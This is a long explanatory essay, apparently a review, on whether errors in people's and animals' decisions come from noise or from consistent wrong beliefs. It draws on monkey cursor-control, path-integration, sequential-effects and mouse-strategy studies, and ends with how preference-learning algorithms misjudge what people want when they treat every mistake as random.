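The experimenter observes the targets and the rides, knows the cart's true speed, and fits the speed the person believes it has. The time this person held the button would be reasonable for someone who thought the cart moved at 0.8 meters per second. The wrong belief accounts for more than 99% of the squared error, and the last column shows the remaining noise.

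The fit assumes that the person wants to stop on the target. Someone who knew the true speed but wanted to stop well past it would produce the same rides. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by setting the goal themselves, through instructions or rewards, and fitting only the beliefs. An algorithm that has to learn a person's goals and beliefs together can't treat the goal as known.

The estimate of leftover noise will be too large if the researchers' model omits a consistent wrong belief the person holds, and too small if the model is so flexible that it fits random errors as if they were beliefs. If the model had a separate believed speed for every ride, the table would show no remaining error, however random the rides were. Researchers guard against this by fitting the model to some trials and testing it on others.

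### Steering a cursor with neurons

Nobody knows exactly how the brain's commands move an arm, so it is hard to say whether an animal's beliefs about its arm are wrong. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, got around this by giving two monkeys something simpler to control. Electrodes in the primary motor cortex, an area that helps direct movement, recorded an average of 26 neurons or small clusters of neurons in one monkey and 39 in the other. A computer turned this activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen, using the formula

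cursor velocity = B × u + b

Here u is a list of recent spike counts. B determines how far and in which direction a spike from each neuron moves the cursor, and b cancels the movement that the neurons' normal background firing would cause. The experimenters set B and b after 40 to 50 calibration trials at the start of each day, so they knew the true mapping exactly. They had also recorded every neuron that affected the cursor.

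The monkeys earned water by moving the cursor from the center of the screen to one of 16 targets around it. They nearly always succeeded, taking less than a second on average, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. Golub and colleagues wanted to know whether noise or a wrong belief about the mapping caused these detours.

The monkeys saw the cursor with a delay. Their neurons took at least 100 milliseconds to respond to a new target in one monkey and 133 in the other. Even so, their commands pointed closest to the target when the researchers drew them from the cursor's current position, not from the position the monkeys had last been able to see. The monkeys must therefore have predicted where the cursor was. The researchers assumed that a monkey did this with its own version of B and b, in three steps repeated about 30 times a second:

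1. It starts from the last cursor position and velocity it has seen.
2. It adds the movement it expects from the commands it has sent since then.
3. It sends a command that, by its own mapping, will move the cursor straight toward the target from the predicted position.

A computer searched for the mapping under which the recorded activity came closest to following these steps. The fit assumed that the monkeys aimed straight at the target but did not assume any particular speed.

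To test the result, the researchers left out one trial for each target and fitted the mapping to the rest. For the left-out trials, they used the fitted mapping to calculate where the monkey thought the cursor was heading. The calculation used the neural activity and the last view of the cursor, but not the location of the target. They then compared the angles by which this heading and the real cursor's heading missed the target.

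The average angular error was 70% smaller under the fitted mapping in one monkey and 59% smaller in the other, or about 65% overall. Even when the cursor strayed off course, the direction given by the fitted mapping was usually straight toward the target. These percentages are reductions in the average size of the angular error, whereas the percentages from the card game and the gambling games are shares of variance. If every angular error shrank by 65%, the mean squared error would fall by 88%.

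### How a fixed mismatch produces scattered errors

A wrong mapping does not spoil every movement equally, because many patterns of neural activity can produce the same movement. Suppose that only two neurons control the cursor and that its speed is the sum of their spike counts. The monkey wrongly believes that the speed is twice the first neuron's count and that the second neuron does nothing. To reach a speed of 4, it fires the first neuron twice and pays no attention to the second:

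| First neuron | Second neuron | Speed the monkey expects | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

All three commands are correct under the monkey's own mapping. An experimenter who recorded only the cursor would see speeds scattered around 4 and could easily attribute the scatter to noise. When Golub and colleagues fitted their model to the cursor's movements instead of the neural activity, it did not explain the errors.

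The second neuron's variability must still have a source, which could be internal noise. If so, the wrong model and the noise jointly cause the error, as in Beck and colleagues' striped-pattern example. A monkey with the correct mapping would have reason to control the second neuron or compensate for it, and if that neuron always fired twice, the mistake would not show. The 65% is therefore best understood as error that a correct belief might remove, not as error that would occur without any noise.

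### Whether the fit absorbs noise

Testing the mapping on new trials rules out overfitting to chance events, but noise can also have structure that persists across trials. If two neurons always vary together, a mapping that subtracts one from the other will cancel their shared noise on new trials too. The experimenters had calibrated the real mapping from only 40 to 50 trials, so a better way of reading the neurons may well have existed. Fitting a flexible mapping could recover it even if the monkey's beliefs about the real mapping were correct.

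Golub and colleagues tested this possibility with a simulation in which the monkey's mapping was correct and noise caused every error. For each of 32 directions, they averaged all the recorded activity that would have moved the cursor that way. They treated the average as the intended command and departures from it as noise, then added randomly chosen departures to the intended commands. The simulated commands had larger errors under the fitted mapping than under the real one, the opposite of what the researchers had found in the monkeys.

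This control is weaker than it looks because the researchers sorted the activity by the direction it pushed the cursor rather than the direction of the target. If noise had pushed the cursor 20 degrees off course, the simulation would have counted that error as intended. The simulation therefore left out much of the noise that would matter if the monkey's mapping were correct, which made the real mapping look better.

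Another control scrambled the part of the neural activity that had no effect on the cursor, leaving the cursor's path unchanged. The fitted mappings then explained none of the error, which shows that their earlier success depended on real patterns among the neurons. But scrambling would destroy patterns of shared noise along with any trace of the monkey's intentions, so this control can't distinguish between them.

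Part of the 65% also came from smoothing. The fitted mapping used the last velocity the monkey had seen and spread the effect of each command over time, which steadies the predicted heading. Without these features, the fitted mapping's average miss was 54% smaller than that of the unsmoothed cursor commands in one monkey and 46% smaller in the other. By this stricter measure, a wrong belief about how neurons move the cursor accounts for about half of the error.

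The fitted mapping implied that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller before the target appeared, and to move it faster afterward, than they managed. Golub and colleagues count this as independent support because the fit assumed nothing about speed. These intended speeds suit the task, but a mapping that decoded the neural activity more accurately would probably imply them too.

### Changing the mapping

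The best evidence that the fitted mapping reflects what the monkey had learned comes from 36 experiments with one of the two animals. After about 170 successful trials, the researchers rotated the directions in which neurons pushed the cursor. In 20 of the experiments they rotated the directions for half the neurons by 60 degrees, and in the others they rotated them for a quarter of the neurons by 90 degrees or for all the neurons by 30 degrees. The monkey then made about 365 successful movements with the new mapping.

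When the experimenters changed the mapping, the cursor's errors jumped and then gradually fell. Golub and colleagues repeatedly estimated the monkey's mapping from the latest 48 trials and found that it moved toward the new one. When they restored the original mapping, the estimate moved back. An estimate from just before the change fitted the monkey's activity less and less well as the animal learned. A fit that only canceled a fixed pattern of noise would not be expected to follow the experimenters' changes.

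The monkey might have learned something simpler than a new mapping, though. If the cursor keeps veering 30 degrees to the right, a monkey can compensate by aiming 30 degrees to the left of the target. Because the fit assumes that the monkey always aims straight at the target, this strategy would show up in the fit as a change of belief.

The monkey never fully learned either mapping. Even before the change, the estimated mismatch stayed about the same from the first trials to the last. Golub and colleagues suggest that errors were too rare to motivate the monkey to improve and that more practice with one mapping might have removed the mismatch. The monkeys were also given a newly calibrated mapping every day. Wrong beliefs are less surprising here than they would be for an arm an animal has used all its life, so the 65% probably does not apply to ordinary movement.

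### Wrong beliefs about speed

Someone who walks through a dark room can keep track of their position by adding up their own movements. This is called path integration, and people are not very good at it. Several groups have fitted models to people's errors and reached different conclusions about what causes them.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias* (Lakshminarasimhan, 2018), people steered through a virtual environment to a goal and had to judge their movement from optic flow, the way the scene streams past a moving observer. They usually traveled too far and turned too much, like the person on the cart.

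There were two possible explanations. One was that people judged their speed correctly but gradually lost part of the running total, as if it were leaking away. The other was that they expected to move slowly and so underestimated their speed. Both make people feel that they have traveled less far than they have, but the errors grow differently with distance. *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* gives a formula for a leaky total, which the paper applies to people who judge a distance they have just traveled:

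perceived distance = (gain / α) × (1 − exp(−α × distance))

Gain is the amount added to the total for each meter traveled, and α sets the strength of the leak. With a gain of 1 and a leak of 0.1 per meter, 4 meters feel like 3.3 and 8 meters feel like 5.5. With a gain of 0.8 and no leak, they feel like 3.2 and 6.4. The two explanations are hard to tell apart over short distances, but not over longer ones.

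Lakshminarasimhan found that an expectation of slow speeds explained people's errors better than a leak. The model also predicted that people would switch from overshooting to undershooting at long distances. Each additional meter makes them less sure of their position, so stopping early may give them a better chance of ending near the goal. Further experiments confirmed the switch.

This explanation still requires noise. In a Bayesian model, an expectation about speed affects the estimate only when the evidence is uncertain, and the undershooting results from uncertainty that builds up along the way. The fit shows that people respond consistently to noisy evidence, which makes their average error predictable.

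The task can even reverse the direction of the error. People typically underestimate how far they have gone when they adjust a target to match a journey, and overestimate it when they travel to a target. The leak model can explain both results, because the leak reduces estimates of the distance traveled in the first task and of the distance still to go in the second. A result from one task is therefore a poor guide to the belief a person holds in another.

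### Wrong beliefs about a joystick

In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) changed the controls from trial to trial. Xaq Pitkow, who co-wrote "Not Noisy, Just Wrong", also worked on this study. Fifteen people sat on a moving platform and used a joystick to steer to a target that they had seen for one second, between 2.5 and 5.5 meters away. They got no feedback on how close they came. Each completed about 1,450 trials, a third with optic flow alone, a third in darkness with only the platform's motion, and a third with both.

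On some trials the joystick set the speed almost directly, as in normal driving. On others it was sluggish and mainly set the acceleration, so people kept sliding after they released it, as on ice. A time constant, usually between 0.6 and 3 seconds, measured this sluggishness. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that a typical journey would take about the same time whatever the time constant was.

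On average, people covered 88% of the distance to the target with optic flow, 76% with the platform's motion alone, and 85% with both. They also traveled farther when the joystick was more sluggish, as they would if they underestimated how long they would keep sliding and braked too late.

Stavropoulos and colleagues modeled each person's estimate of the time constant as a compromise between its true value and a fixed expectation. They then recalculated every journey using the estimated time constant to find where the person would have believed they had stopped. They chose the expectation and its strength to bring these believed stopping points as close as possible to the person's usual response to each target.

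In darkness, the spread of the expectation was on average 0.3 times that of the evidence. In a Gaussian model, that ratio gives the evidence about 8% of the weight. A person who expected a typical time constant of 1.8 seconds would estimate the time constant of a very sluggish joystick as about 1.9 seconds when it was actually 3. With optic flow, the ratio was close to 1, so people gave the evidence and their expectation about equal weight.

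Once the researchers had allowed for these beliefs, the remaining errors no longer depended on the time constant. This is a weak test, because the model was fitted to make the errors small. A comparison with a model in which people ignored every change in the joystick was more informative. That model failed when people could see optic flow, but it did as well as the full model in darkness. The dark trials therefore can't show whether people misjudged the changes or ignored them.

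The study explains why the errors depended on the joystick, but that dependence accounts for only part of the variability. After the researchers removed each person's usual response to each target, the remaining distance errors had an average correlation with the time constant of 0.52 in darkness and 0.36 with optic flow. Squaring these figures suggests that the joystick explained roughly 27% and 13% of the variance. For turning errors, the share was about 5% in both conditions. Most of the variation from trial to trial had some other cause, which could have been noise or beliefs that the model left out.

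People steer by what they see as well as by their beliefs about the controls. Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, gave similar tasks to people and macaques, and in one version pushed them off course at unpredictable moments. Both species relied heavily on optic flow to reach the target. Good sensory evidence limits the errors that a wrong belief can cause, which fits Stavropoulos and colleagues' finding that the joystick had a smaller effect when participants could see the ground moving.

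Stavropoulos and colleagues' participants got no feedback, so they could make the same mistake hundreds of times without finding out, which probably helped their wrong beliefs persist. Chin and Burge's observers, who did get feedback, showed almost no sign of using a wrong rule. Whether feedback would correct wrong beliefs about the joystick remains to be tested.

### Noise that grows with distance

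Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, concluded that noise is the main cause of path integration errors. Their participants, 30 young adults and 26 people aged 62 to 78, walked through a real room while a headset showed them a virtual plain. They could tell from distant landmarks which way they were facing, but not where they were or how far they had gone. An experimenter led them along curved paths about 18 meters long. At up to four stops, they turned to face the starting point and said how far away it was.

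The model updated a person's estimate of their position as they moved:

change in estimate = gain × movement − leak × estimate + constant bias + noise

It also included errors in reporting the distance and direction at each stop. To measure the importance of each source, the researchers calculated how much the squared error would fall if that source were perfect:

| Source of error | Reduction in squared error |
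|---|---|
| Noise that accumulates along the path | 50–55% |
| Misjudged speed (gain) | 25–26% |
| Errors in reporting distance | 14–15% |
| Errors in reporting direction | 12–13% |
| Leak | Under 3% |
| Constant bias | Under 3% |

These reductions need not add up to 100%, because the sources interact.

The noise accumulated with distance, not time. Walks with all four stops took 89 seconds on average and walks with a single stop at the end took 35, but the final errors were very similar. Noise in the memory of one's position should have kept building up during the stops. Stangl and colleagues therefore think that most of the noise comes from the senses or from the processing that turns sensory signals into an estimate of speed. Noise in that processing would resemble the inference noise in Drugowitsch and colleagues' card game, which grew with the number of cards.

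Stangl and colleagues give two reasons why earlier studies blamed bias. Those studies had people watch movement on a screen, whereas walking also provides signals from the muscles, the joints and the balance organs of the inner ear. With less information, people may misjudge their speed more. The earlier models also had fewer terms, and a model with no term for accumulating noise can attribute errors caused by noise to a leak or a misjudged speed. Stangl and colleagues' fuller model predicted new data better than simpler versions did, including data from paths they had left out of the fit.

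The second argument also works in reverse, because a noise term will absorb any consistent error that the model leaves out. The model allowed each person to misjudge speed by a constant factor, but not to misjudge left turns differently from right turns. The researchers balanced left and right turns across the paths, so such an error would often have pushed people in opposite directions on different paths and looked like noise. The error would also have grown with distance and stopped growing when the person stood still.

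### Biases that cancel out

Scherer, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration*, found that many people do make this kind of mistake. They re-analyzed 11 earlier studies, including Lakshminarasimhan's, and added an experiment of their own. In many of these studies, an experimenter leads people along two sides of a triangle and asks them to return to the start along the third. The turns are all to the left on some trials and all to the right on others.

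Most studies combine the two kinds of trial. Scherer and colleagues kept them apart and calculated two components of each person's error. One is how much the person overshoots or undershoots turns in both directions, and the other is a tendency to end up left or right of the correct path.

Invented figures for two people show why the separation matters. Each number is the angle, in degrees, by which the person turned too far:

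| Person | Right-hand triangles | Left-hand triangles |
|---|---|---|
| First | +12, +8 | −4, −8 |
| Second | −8, −4 | +8, +12 |

The average of all eight errors is +2 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 8. A researcher who combined the trials would report a small bias and a lot of noise. Analyzing each person separately would not help, because both have the same average and the same spread. The spread falls to 2 degrees only when the researcher also separates left from right. The first person consistently drifts to the right, and the second to the left.

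Across 275 people in the 12 studies, the average drift to one side was 1.4 degrees, which is not clearly different from zero. But individuals drifted considerably, with a standard deviation of about 12 degrees in the walking studies and 8 degrees in the joystick studies. People also turned too far, by 10.6 degrees on average, although some participants in every study that showed this tendency turned too little.

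In their own experiment, Scherer and colleagues asked 27 people to complete triangles on a computer screen, 30 to the left and 30 to the right in random order, and to repeat the task at least three weeks later. A person's drift to one side in the first session explained 33% of the differences in drift between people in the second, and the figure was 62% for turning too far or not far enough. In both sessions, 93% of the participants had a drift to one side too large to be due to chance. Nineteen people also tried a triangle of a different shape, and their drift on the first triangle explained 25% of the differences in drift on the second.

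The cause of the drift is unknown. Scherer and colleagues found no link between it and handedness, and suggest that people may count a left turn as slightly larger or smaller than an equal right turn. That would be a wrong model of one's own movement, stable enough to last for weeks. It is not completely fixed, though, because the average overshoot in people's turns rose by 16 degrees between the sessions.

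These findings do not overturn Stangl and colleagues' estimate. Scherer and colleagues report that the drift to one side made up an average of 21% of a person's total direction error, and as much as 90% for some people. But they first averaged each person's errors over many trials, which removed most of the random scatter, so the 21% is a share of the consistent error only. It does not show how much of the accumulating noise was really a turning bias. Stangl and colleagues' participants could also check their heading against distant landmarks, which should have limited any such bias, whereas Scherer and colleagues' own experiment had no landmarks.

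Researchers could use Stangl and colleagues' data to help answer that question. Every participant walked each of the ten paths at least three times, so they could check how much of a person's error on a path recurred the next time that person walked it, much as in the repeated-stimulus method. They could also fit separate gains for left and right turns and see how far the estimated noise falls. If errors recurred but the extra gains did not explain them, people would be making some other consistent mistake that none of these models includes.

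## How much apparent noise a better model can predict

The noise term in Stangl and colleagues' walking model would include any consistent mistake that the model left out, as would the noise term in any fitted model. Suppose a person keeps guessing how a fair coin will land. On 90% of tosses they name the side that came up last, and on the rest they name the other side. A model that ignores earlier tosses can predict only half of the guesses, while one that includes the last toss predicts 90%. If the exceptions come exactly when the person is tired, adding tiredness to the model lets it predict every guess, so the apparent noise disappears even though the person's behavior is the same.

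### Seeing patterns in random events

People follow recent outcomes even when the odds never change. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, re-analyzed an experiment in which six people pressed one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O". The letters came in random order, so each was equally likely to repeat the previous one or differ from it. But participants responded fastest when a run of repetitions or alternations continued, and slowest when it broke.

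Yu and Cohen compared two beliefs people might hold about the chance of a repetition. Someone who thinks this chance is unknown but fixed will gradually learn that it is about 50%, and each new letter will affect them less. Someone who thinks it could change at any moment has reason to discard old evidence, so recent letters will keep affecting them. Recent letters affected people as strongly in the last 720 trials as in the first 840, which fits only the belief that the chance can change. The best-fitting model assumed that the chance of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with a probability, α, of 0.77, so people behaved as though it changed about once every four trials.

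The exact calculation for this belief is complicated, but a simple rule comes close to it:

new prediction = (1 − α)/2 + (α/3) × latest event + (2α/3) × old prediction

The prediction is the probability of a repetition, and the latest event is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation. The table shows the rule applied to a short sequence, starting from a prediction of 50%. The last row is for someone who believes the odds are fixed and has already seen 100 repetitions and 100 alternations.

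| Latest event | Repeat | Repeat | Alternate | Alternate | Alternate | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next prediction, changing world | 63% | 69% | 47% | 36% | 30% | 52% |
| Next prediction, fixed world | 50.2% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |

The person in the first row assigned the three repetitions probabilities of 50%, 63% and 30%, so they would respond to each at a different speed, even though the rule contains no randomness.

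### False beliefs and costly beliefs

Other experiments show that people can learn how often the world changes, which makes it odd that they never learn that these odds are fixed. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira (2024), in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, offer another explanation: precise beliefs are costly for the brain to maintain, perhaps because they take more neurons or more spikes. In their model, a person settles on the belief that minimizes

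distance from the correct belief + λ × precision of the belief

where λ sets how much precision costs. The solution is to make the belief slightly vaguer after every observation, which multiplies the influence of all earlier observations by 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.25, an event from ten trials ago has only 11% of the influence of the latest one. The belief therefore keeps fluctuating however long the sequence lasts, even though the person never assumes that the odds change.

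*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021) also considers a penalty on believing that the world is unpredictable. A person subject to this penalty settles on odds more lopsided than the real ones. The paper shows that with a fair coin and a high enough penalty, the believed odds jump from one side of 50% to the other whenever the number of heads so far overtakes the number of tails, or the reverse.

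To compare the two costs, Prat-Carrabin and colleagues asked people to predict which of two rods lightning would strike. They analyzed data from 19 people, who each completed ten blocks. In each block, the probability of a strike on the left was fixed between 5% and 95%. People watched 200 strikes and then predicted the next 200, learning after each prediction whether they were right.

Whatever the odds, people were more likely to predict a side if lightning had just struck it. Earlier strikes had a less obvious effect. People were often less likely to predict "left" after the sequence left-right-left than after right-right-left. Someone who keeps track of which strikes follow which would do this, because in the first sequence a left strike was followed by a right one. Among the models tested, only those with a cost on precision and a memory for such transitions reproduced this effect. Yet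 the cost on unpredictability gave the better overall fit for 60% of the participants, and these people showed the effect too, so neither cost explains all of the data.

All of these models also include a random choice rule. With a typical fitted setting, a person who thinks there is a 62% chance of a left strike predicts "left" 80% of the time. The updating rule explains why the person leans left on that trial, and the model treats the other 20% of predictions as noise.

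The lightning experiment can't show whether people forget because they believe the world is changing or because precise beliefs take up mental resources, since both would produce much the same forgetting. In the published reviews of *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the researchers agree that the two accounts are identical at the algorithmic level in this task. They suggest telling the accounts apart by presenting all the observations at once. People would then have no reason to discount any as outdated, but if precision takes up mental resources, they would still be less certain than the evidence warrants.

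In *Learning Patterns in Noise*, Schüür, Tam and Maloney (2013) tried to change people's beliefs directly. Twenty-five people pressed a button to show whether a cartoon figure had appeared on the left or right. During a training phase, the probability of a repetition changed on 18% of trials, and a message announced each change. The new probability averaged two-thirds for 12 people and one-third for the other 13. Before training, people responded faster to alternations than to repetitions. After training, when the odds were again even and fixed, the group that had seen more alternations kept this bias and the other group lost it.

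Simply forgetting old evidence would not produce this result, because the training affected responses long after it ended. The result shows that people bring expectations from one environment into another. However, both groups trained in a changing environment and differed only in what usually followed a change, so the experiment doesn't establish that people follow recent events because they believe the environment changes.

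The two explanations also involve different kinds of suboptimal inference, in Beck and colleagues' sense. A person who thinks the odds keep changing calculates correctly from a wrong model of the world, while a person who finds precision effortful may have the right model and only approximate the calculation. Convincing people that the odds are fixed should help the first person but not the second. Paying for correct predictions might help the second by making precision worth the effort, but it could also simply make people choose less randomly.

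### Lapses that come in runs

Mistakes that look random individually can form a pattern over many trials. In perception experiments, rodents choose wrongly on as many as 10–20% of trials even when the stimulus is obvious. The usual model of these lapses assumes that the animal has the same chance of not paying attention on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier ones.

Ashwood, Roy, Pouget and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this assumption on data from 37 mice. A striped pattern, sometimes clear and sometimes faint, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. It received water for a correct answer, and a burst of noise and a one-second delay for a wrong one. The researchers analyzed the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely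 to appear on either side.

Their model assumes that a mouse is always in one of several hidden states. In each state, the probability of choosing "right" depends on a weighted sum of four inputs:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ × contrast + w₂ + w₃ × last choice + w₄ × last stimulus side)))

The contrast is positive for patterns on the right and negative for patterns on the left, and w₂ is a constant preference for one side. Each state has its own weights. Between trials, the mouse either stays in its current state or switches to another, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The usual lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the chance of a lapse doesn't depend on the mouse's previous state.

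A three-state model predicted new choices better than the lapse model for all 37 mice. Most mice had an "engaged" state, in which they relied on the stimulus, one state in which they favored the left, and one in which they favored the right. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% when engaged and about 60% in the other states. It stayed in the same state from one trial to the next with a probability of 0.94 to 0.98, so each state lasted 17 to 50 trials on average. A plot of this mouse's accuracy against contrast would not reveal these long stretches in one state, because lapses scattered across trials can produce exactly the same curve.

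A model with a single strategy predicted 78% of the mice's choices on average. The three-state model did about 4 percentage points better than that model and about 3 points better than the lapse model. For one mouse, the improvements were 12 and 7 points. These gains are modest, but the evidence for them is very strong. For the mouse described above, the three-state model gave each new choice a probability about 6% higher, on average, than the lapse model did. Over 900 test trials, the whole set of choices is therefore about 10²⁴ times as probable under the three-state model. That model still failed to predict almost a fifth of the average mouse's choices.

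The repeated-stimulus method counts the effects of switches between states as random, so the 14% fixed share in Wang and Wilson's gambling games would not include any such effects.

The model detects the switches but doesn't explain them. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links changes in mice's performance to how alert they are and how they move. In a 2022 interview with Medical Xpress, Ashwood asked whether mice disengage to explore or because they have limited energy. A mouse that disengages to save energy may still fully understand the task.

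### Using neural networks to find missing structure

Ashwood and colleagues had to suppose that hidden states existed before they could look for them. Neural networks trained on people's or animals' choices require fewer such assumptions, so researchers can use them to estimate how much structure the standard models miss.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used these networks to predict the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people in tasks where they learned which choices brought rewards. A recurrent network has internal units whose values carry over from one trial to the next. On each trial, the network updated these values using the last choice and its outcome, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 standard models on the animal data and more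 than ten on the human data.

The networks predicted new choices better than the standard models in every dataset. For the animals, networks with one to four units did as well as much larger ones. The best networks for people usually had 5 to 20 units. Because the networks were small, the researchers could also see what the standard models had missed. For example, some subjects' learning rates varied, and their tendency to repeat a choice depended on the situation.

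The networks also predicted the animals' choices better than a model that applied perfect calculation to the true structure of the task, so the animals were not behaving optimally. But this doesn't identify the cause, because a network can learn that a mouse tends to repeat its last choice without revealing whether the mouse has a false belief about the rewards or a habit.

Even the smallest networks had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a standard model, so they might have been fitting chance events. Ji-An and colleagues checked this by training networks on the choices of simulated animals whose rules they knew. The networks predicted those choices as well as the true rule did, but no better. Their advantage over standard models on real animals therefore reflects regularities in the animals' behavior.

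Because they are so flexible, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject to outperform the standard models, but the people in these experiments had completed only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on all subjects' choices, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for a single subject. In one of the mouse tasks, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

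Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It is a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that the researchers trained further on Psych-101, a collection of data from many psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives its score on a task in which people make two choices in a row to reach a reward. The score is the prediction loss, the average of

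−ln(probability that the model gave to the choice the person made)

A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, and a model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Centaur's loss was 0.51, about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect prediction.

### What a remaining error means

A loss of 0.51 does not reveal how noisy people are. On average, the loss on new data is the sum of two parts:

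loss = randomness that remains given the model's inputs + mismatch between the model and the person

The mismatch is never negative. If a person chose their preferred option with probability 0.8 on each trial, even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.50, almost the same as Centaur's. But Centaur could have the same loss for a person who followed a fixed rule, if it had learned the rule badly or lacked one of the rule's inputs. For the person guessing coin tosses, the model that ignores earlier tosses has a loss of 0.69, the model that includes the last toss has a loss of 0.33, and the model that also includes tiredness has a loss of 0.

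When a better model lowers the loss on new data, some of what looked like noise was predictable. The improvement gives a lower bound on how much, because the next model may predict more. When larger networks stop improving, as they did on Ji-An and colleagues' animal data, the plateau suggests that little structure remains to be found in the record of past choices and rewards. Behavior could still depend on inputs that the network never received, such as the animal's alertness.

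Critics of Centaur object that good prediction is not an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, and argues that it could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from humans. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less for measuring predictability, where researchers want a method that picks up any regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also describes evidence that Centaur reproduces the range of human strategies in the two-choice task, although a model can reproduce people's mistakes without showing why they make them. When Centaur played by itself, it produced a mixture of players who planned ahead, players who mostly repeated whatever had been rewarded, and players in between, much as a group of people does.

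Some predictable behavior begins with random noise. Suppose a person picks the left rod by chance and then tends to stick with it. A model that sees the first choice can predict the second, although nothing could have predicted the first. When Prat-Carrabin and colleagues allowed for this tendency in the lightning task, their models repeated the previous answer on about 21% of trials regardless of the evidence. The noisy learning that Findling and colleagues studied and the linked samples that Sanborn and colleagues propose would also leave traces that help predict later choices. An improvement in prediction therefore sets a minimum on how much of the variability has structure of any kind, but not on how much comes from errors that would recur if the same trial were repeated.

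Variation can also be useful. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to buy apricots from imaginary suppliers in blocks of 10 or 20 purchases. Before each purchase, people could spend coins to sample the suppliers' fruit, but they had only two to four coins per purchase on average. The best plan was to spend the same number of coins on sampling before every purchase when good suppliers were common, but to spend more before some purchases than others when good suppliers were rare.

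People adjusted to these conditions, but their spending varied more than the best plan required. Some of the variation came from saving coins for later and from reacting to recent rewards. Vidal and colleagues could explain the excess by assuming that people had three goals besides getting good fruit: making the final choice of supplier clearer, avoiding purchases left entirely to chance, and varying their behavior. None of these goals involves a false belief about the suppliers, and the excess variation had only a modest effect on people's results. The third goal is a less convincing explanation than the first two. A desire for variety predicts that spending will vary but does little to predict which purchases will get more coins, so it may partly be another name for noise.

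## What preference learners infer when they treat every mistake as noise

A psychologist who mistakes a consistent error for noise will overestimate how random people are. A preference learner that does the same can also misjudge what people want.

### Two buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The left button leads to outcome G with probability 0.9 and otherwise to outcome H, and the right button does the reverse. A learner watches someone press the buttons many times and has to work out how much that person values G compared with H. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it works back from actions to rewards.

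Rearranging the softmax rule for two options gives

ln(share of left presses / share of right presses) = β × (value of left − value of right)

The learner also needs to know what the person expects each button to do. Designers usually assume that people know the true odds. The left button is then worth 0.9G + 0.1H and the right button 0.1G + 0.9H, a difference of 0.8 × (G − H), so

β × (G − H) = ln(share of left presses / share of right presses) / 0.8

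This treats every press of the less valuable button as a random slip by someone who has valued both buttons correctly. The table shows what the learner infers about four people who all want G equally:

| Person | Left presses | Inferred β × (G − H) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the buttons | 95% | +3.68 |
| Knows the buttons, but presses at random a fifth of the time | 86% | +2.27 |
| Has the buttons confused in half of the rooms | 50% | 0 |
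| Has the buttons confused everywhere | 5% | −3.68 |

The person who is confused everywhere presses the right-hand button 95% of the time, hoping for G, and the learner infers that they prefer H. The learner would get the correct answer, +3.68, from the same presses if it used the person's beliefs about the buttons.

If someone uses the machine in several rooms and confuses the buttons in half of them, a learner that pools the data will infer that the person is indifferent between G and H. Analyzing each room separately would not solve the problem, because the learner would then infer that the person wants G in some rooms and H in others.

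More data makes these wrong answers look more certain. The standard error of the −3.68 estimate is about 0.57 after 100 presses and 0.06 after 10,000. Random presses do less damage because they shrink the estimate toward zero, as a weaker preference for G would, but don't change its sign.

Milder false beliefs also distort the inferred preference less. If the person thinks that each button has its usual effect with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9, the learner underestimates the preference by an eighth. If they think the probability is 0.5, the learner infers no preference, and below 0.5 it gets the sign wrong.

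The false belief may also be the learner's own. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a learner with an inexact model of the world. Errors in that model add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual error due to limited data.

### How wrong a model of people can be

Most research on this problem before 2025 used simulated people, because researchers can't observe a real person's rewards to check the learner's answer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as shortsightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In small artificial worlds with 64 possible sets of rewards, they compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed softmax noise. The learner that assumed softmax noise could do worse than if it had ignored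 the person's behavior and kept its initial guess about the rewards.

In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that used a softmax noise model. Even a learner that modeled the wrong form of shortsightedness could do better than the softmax learner.

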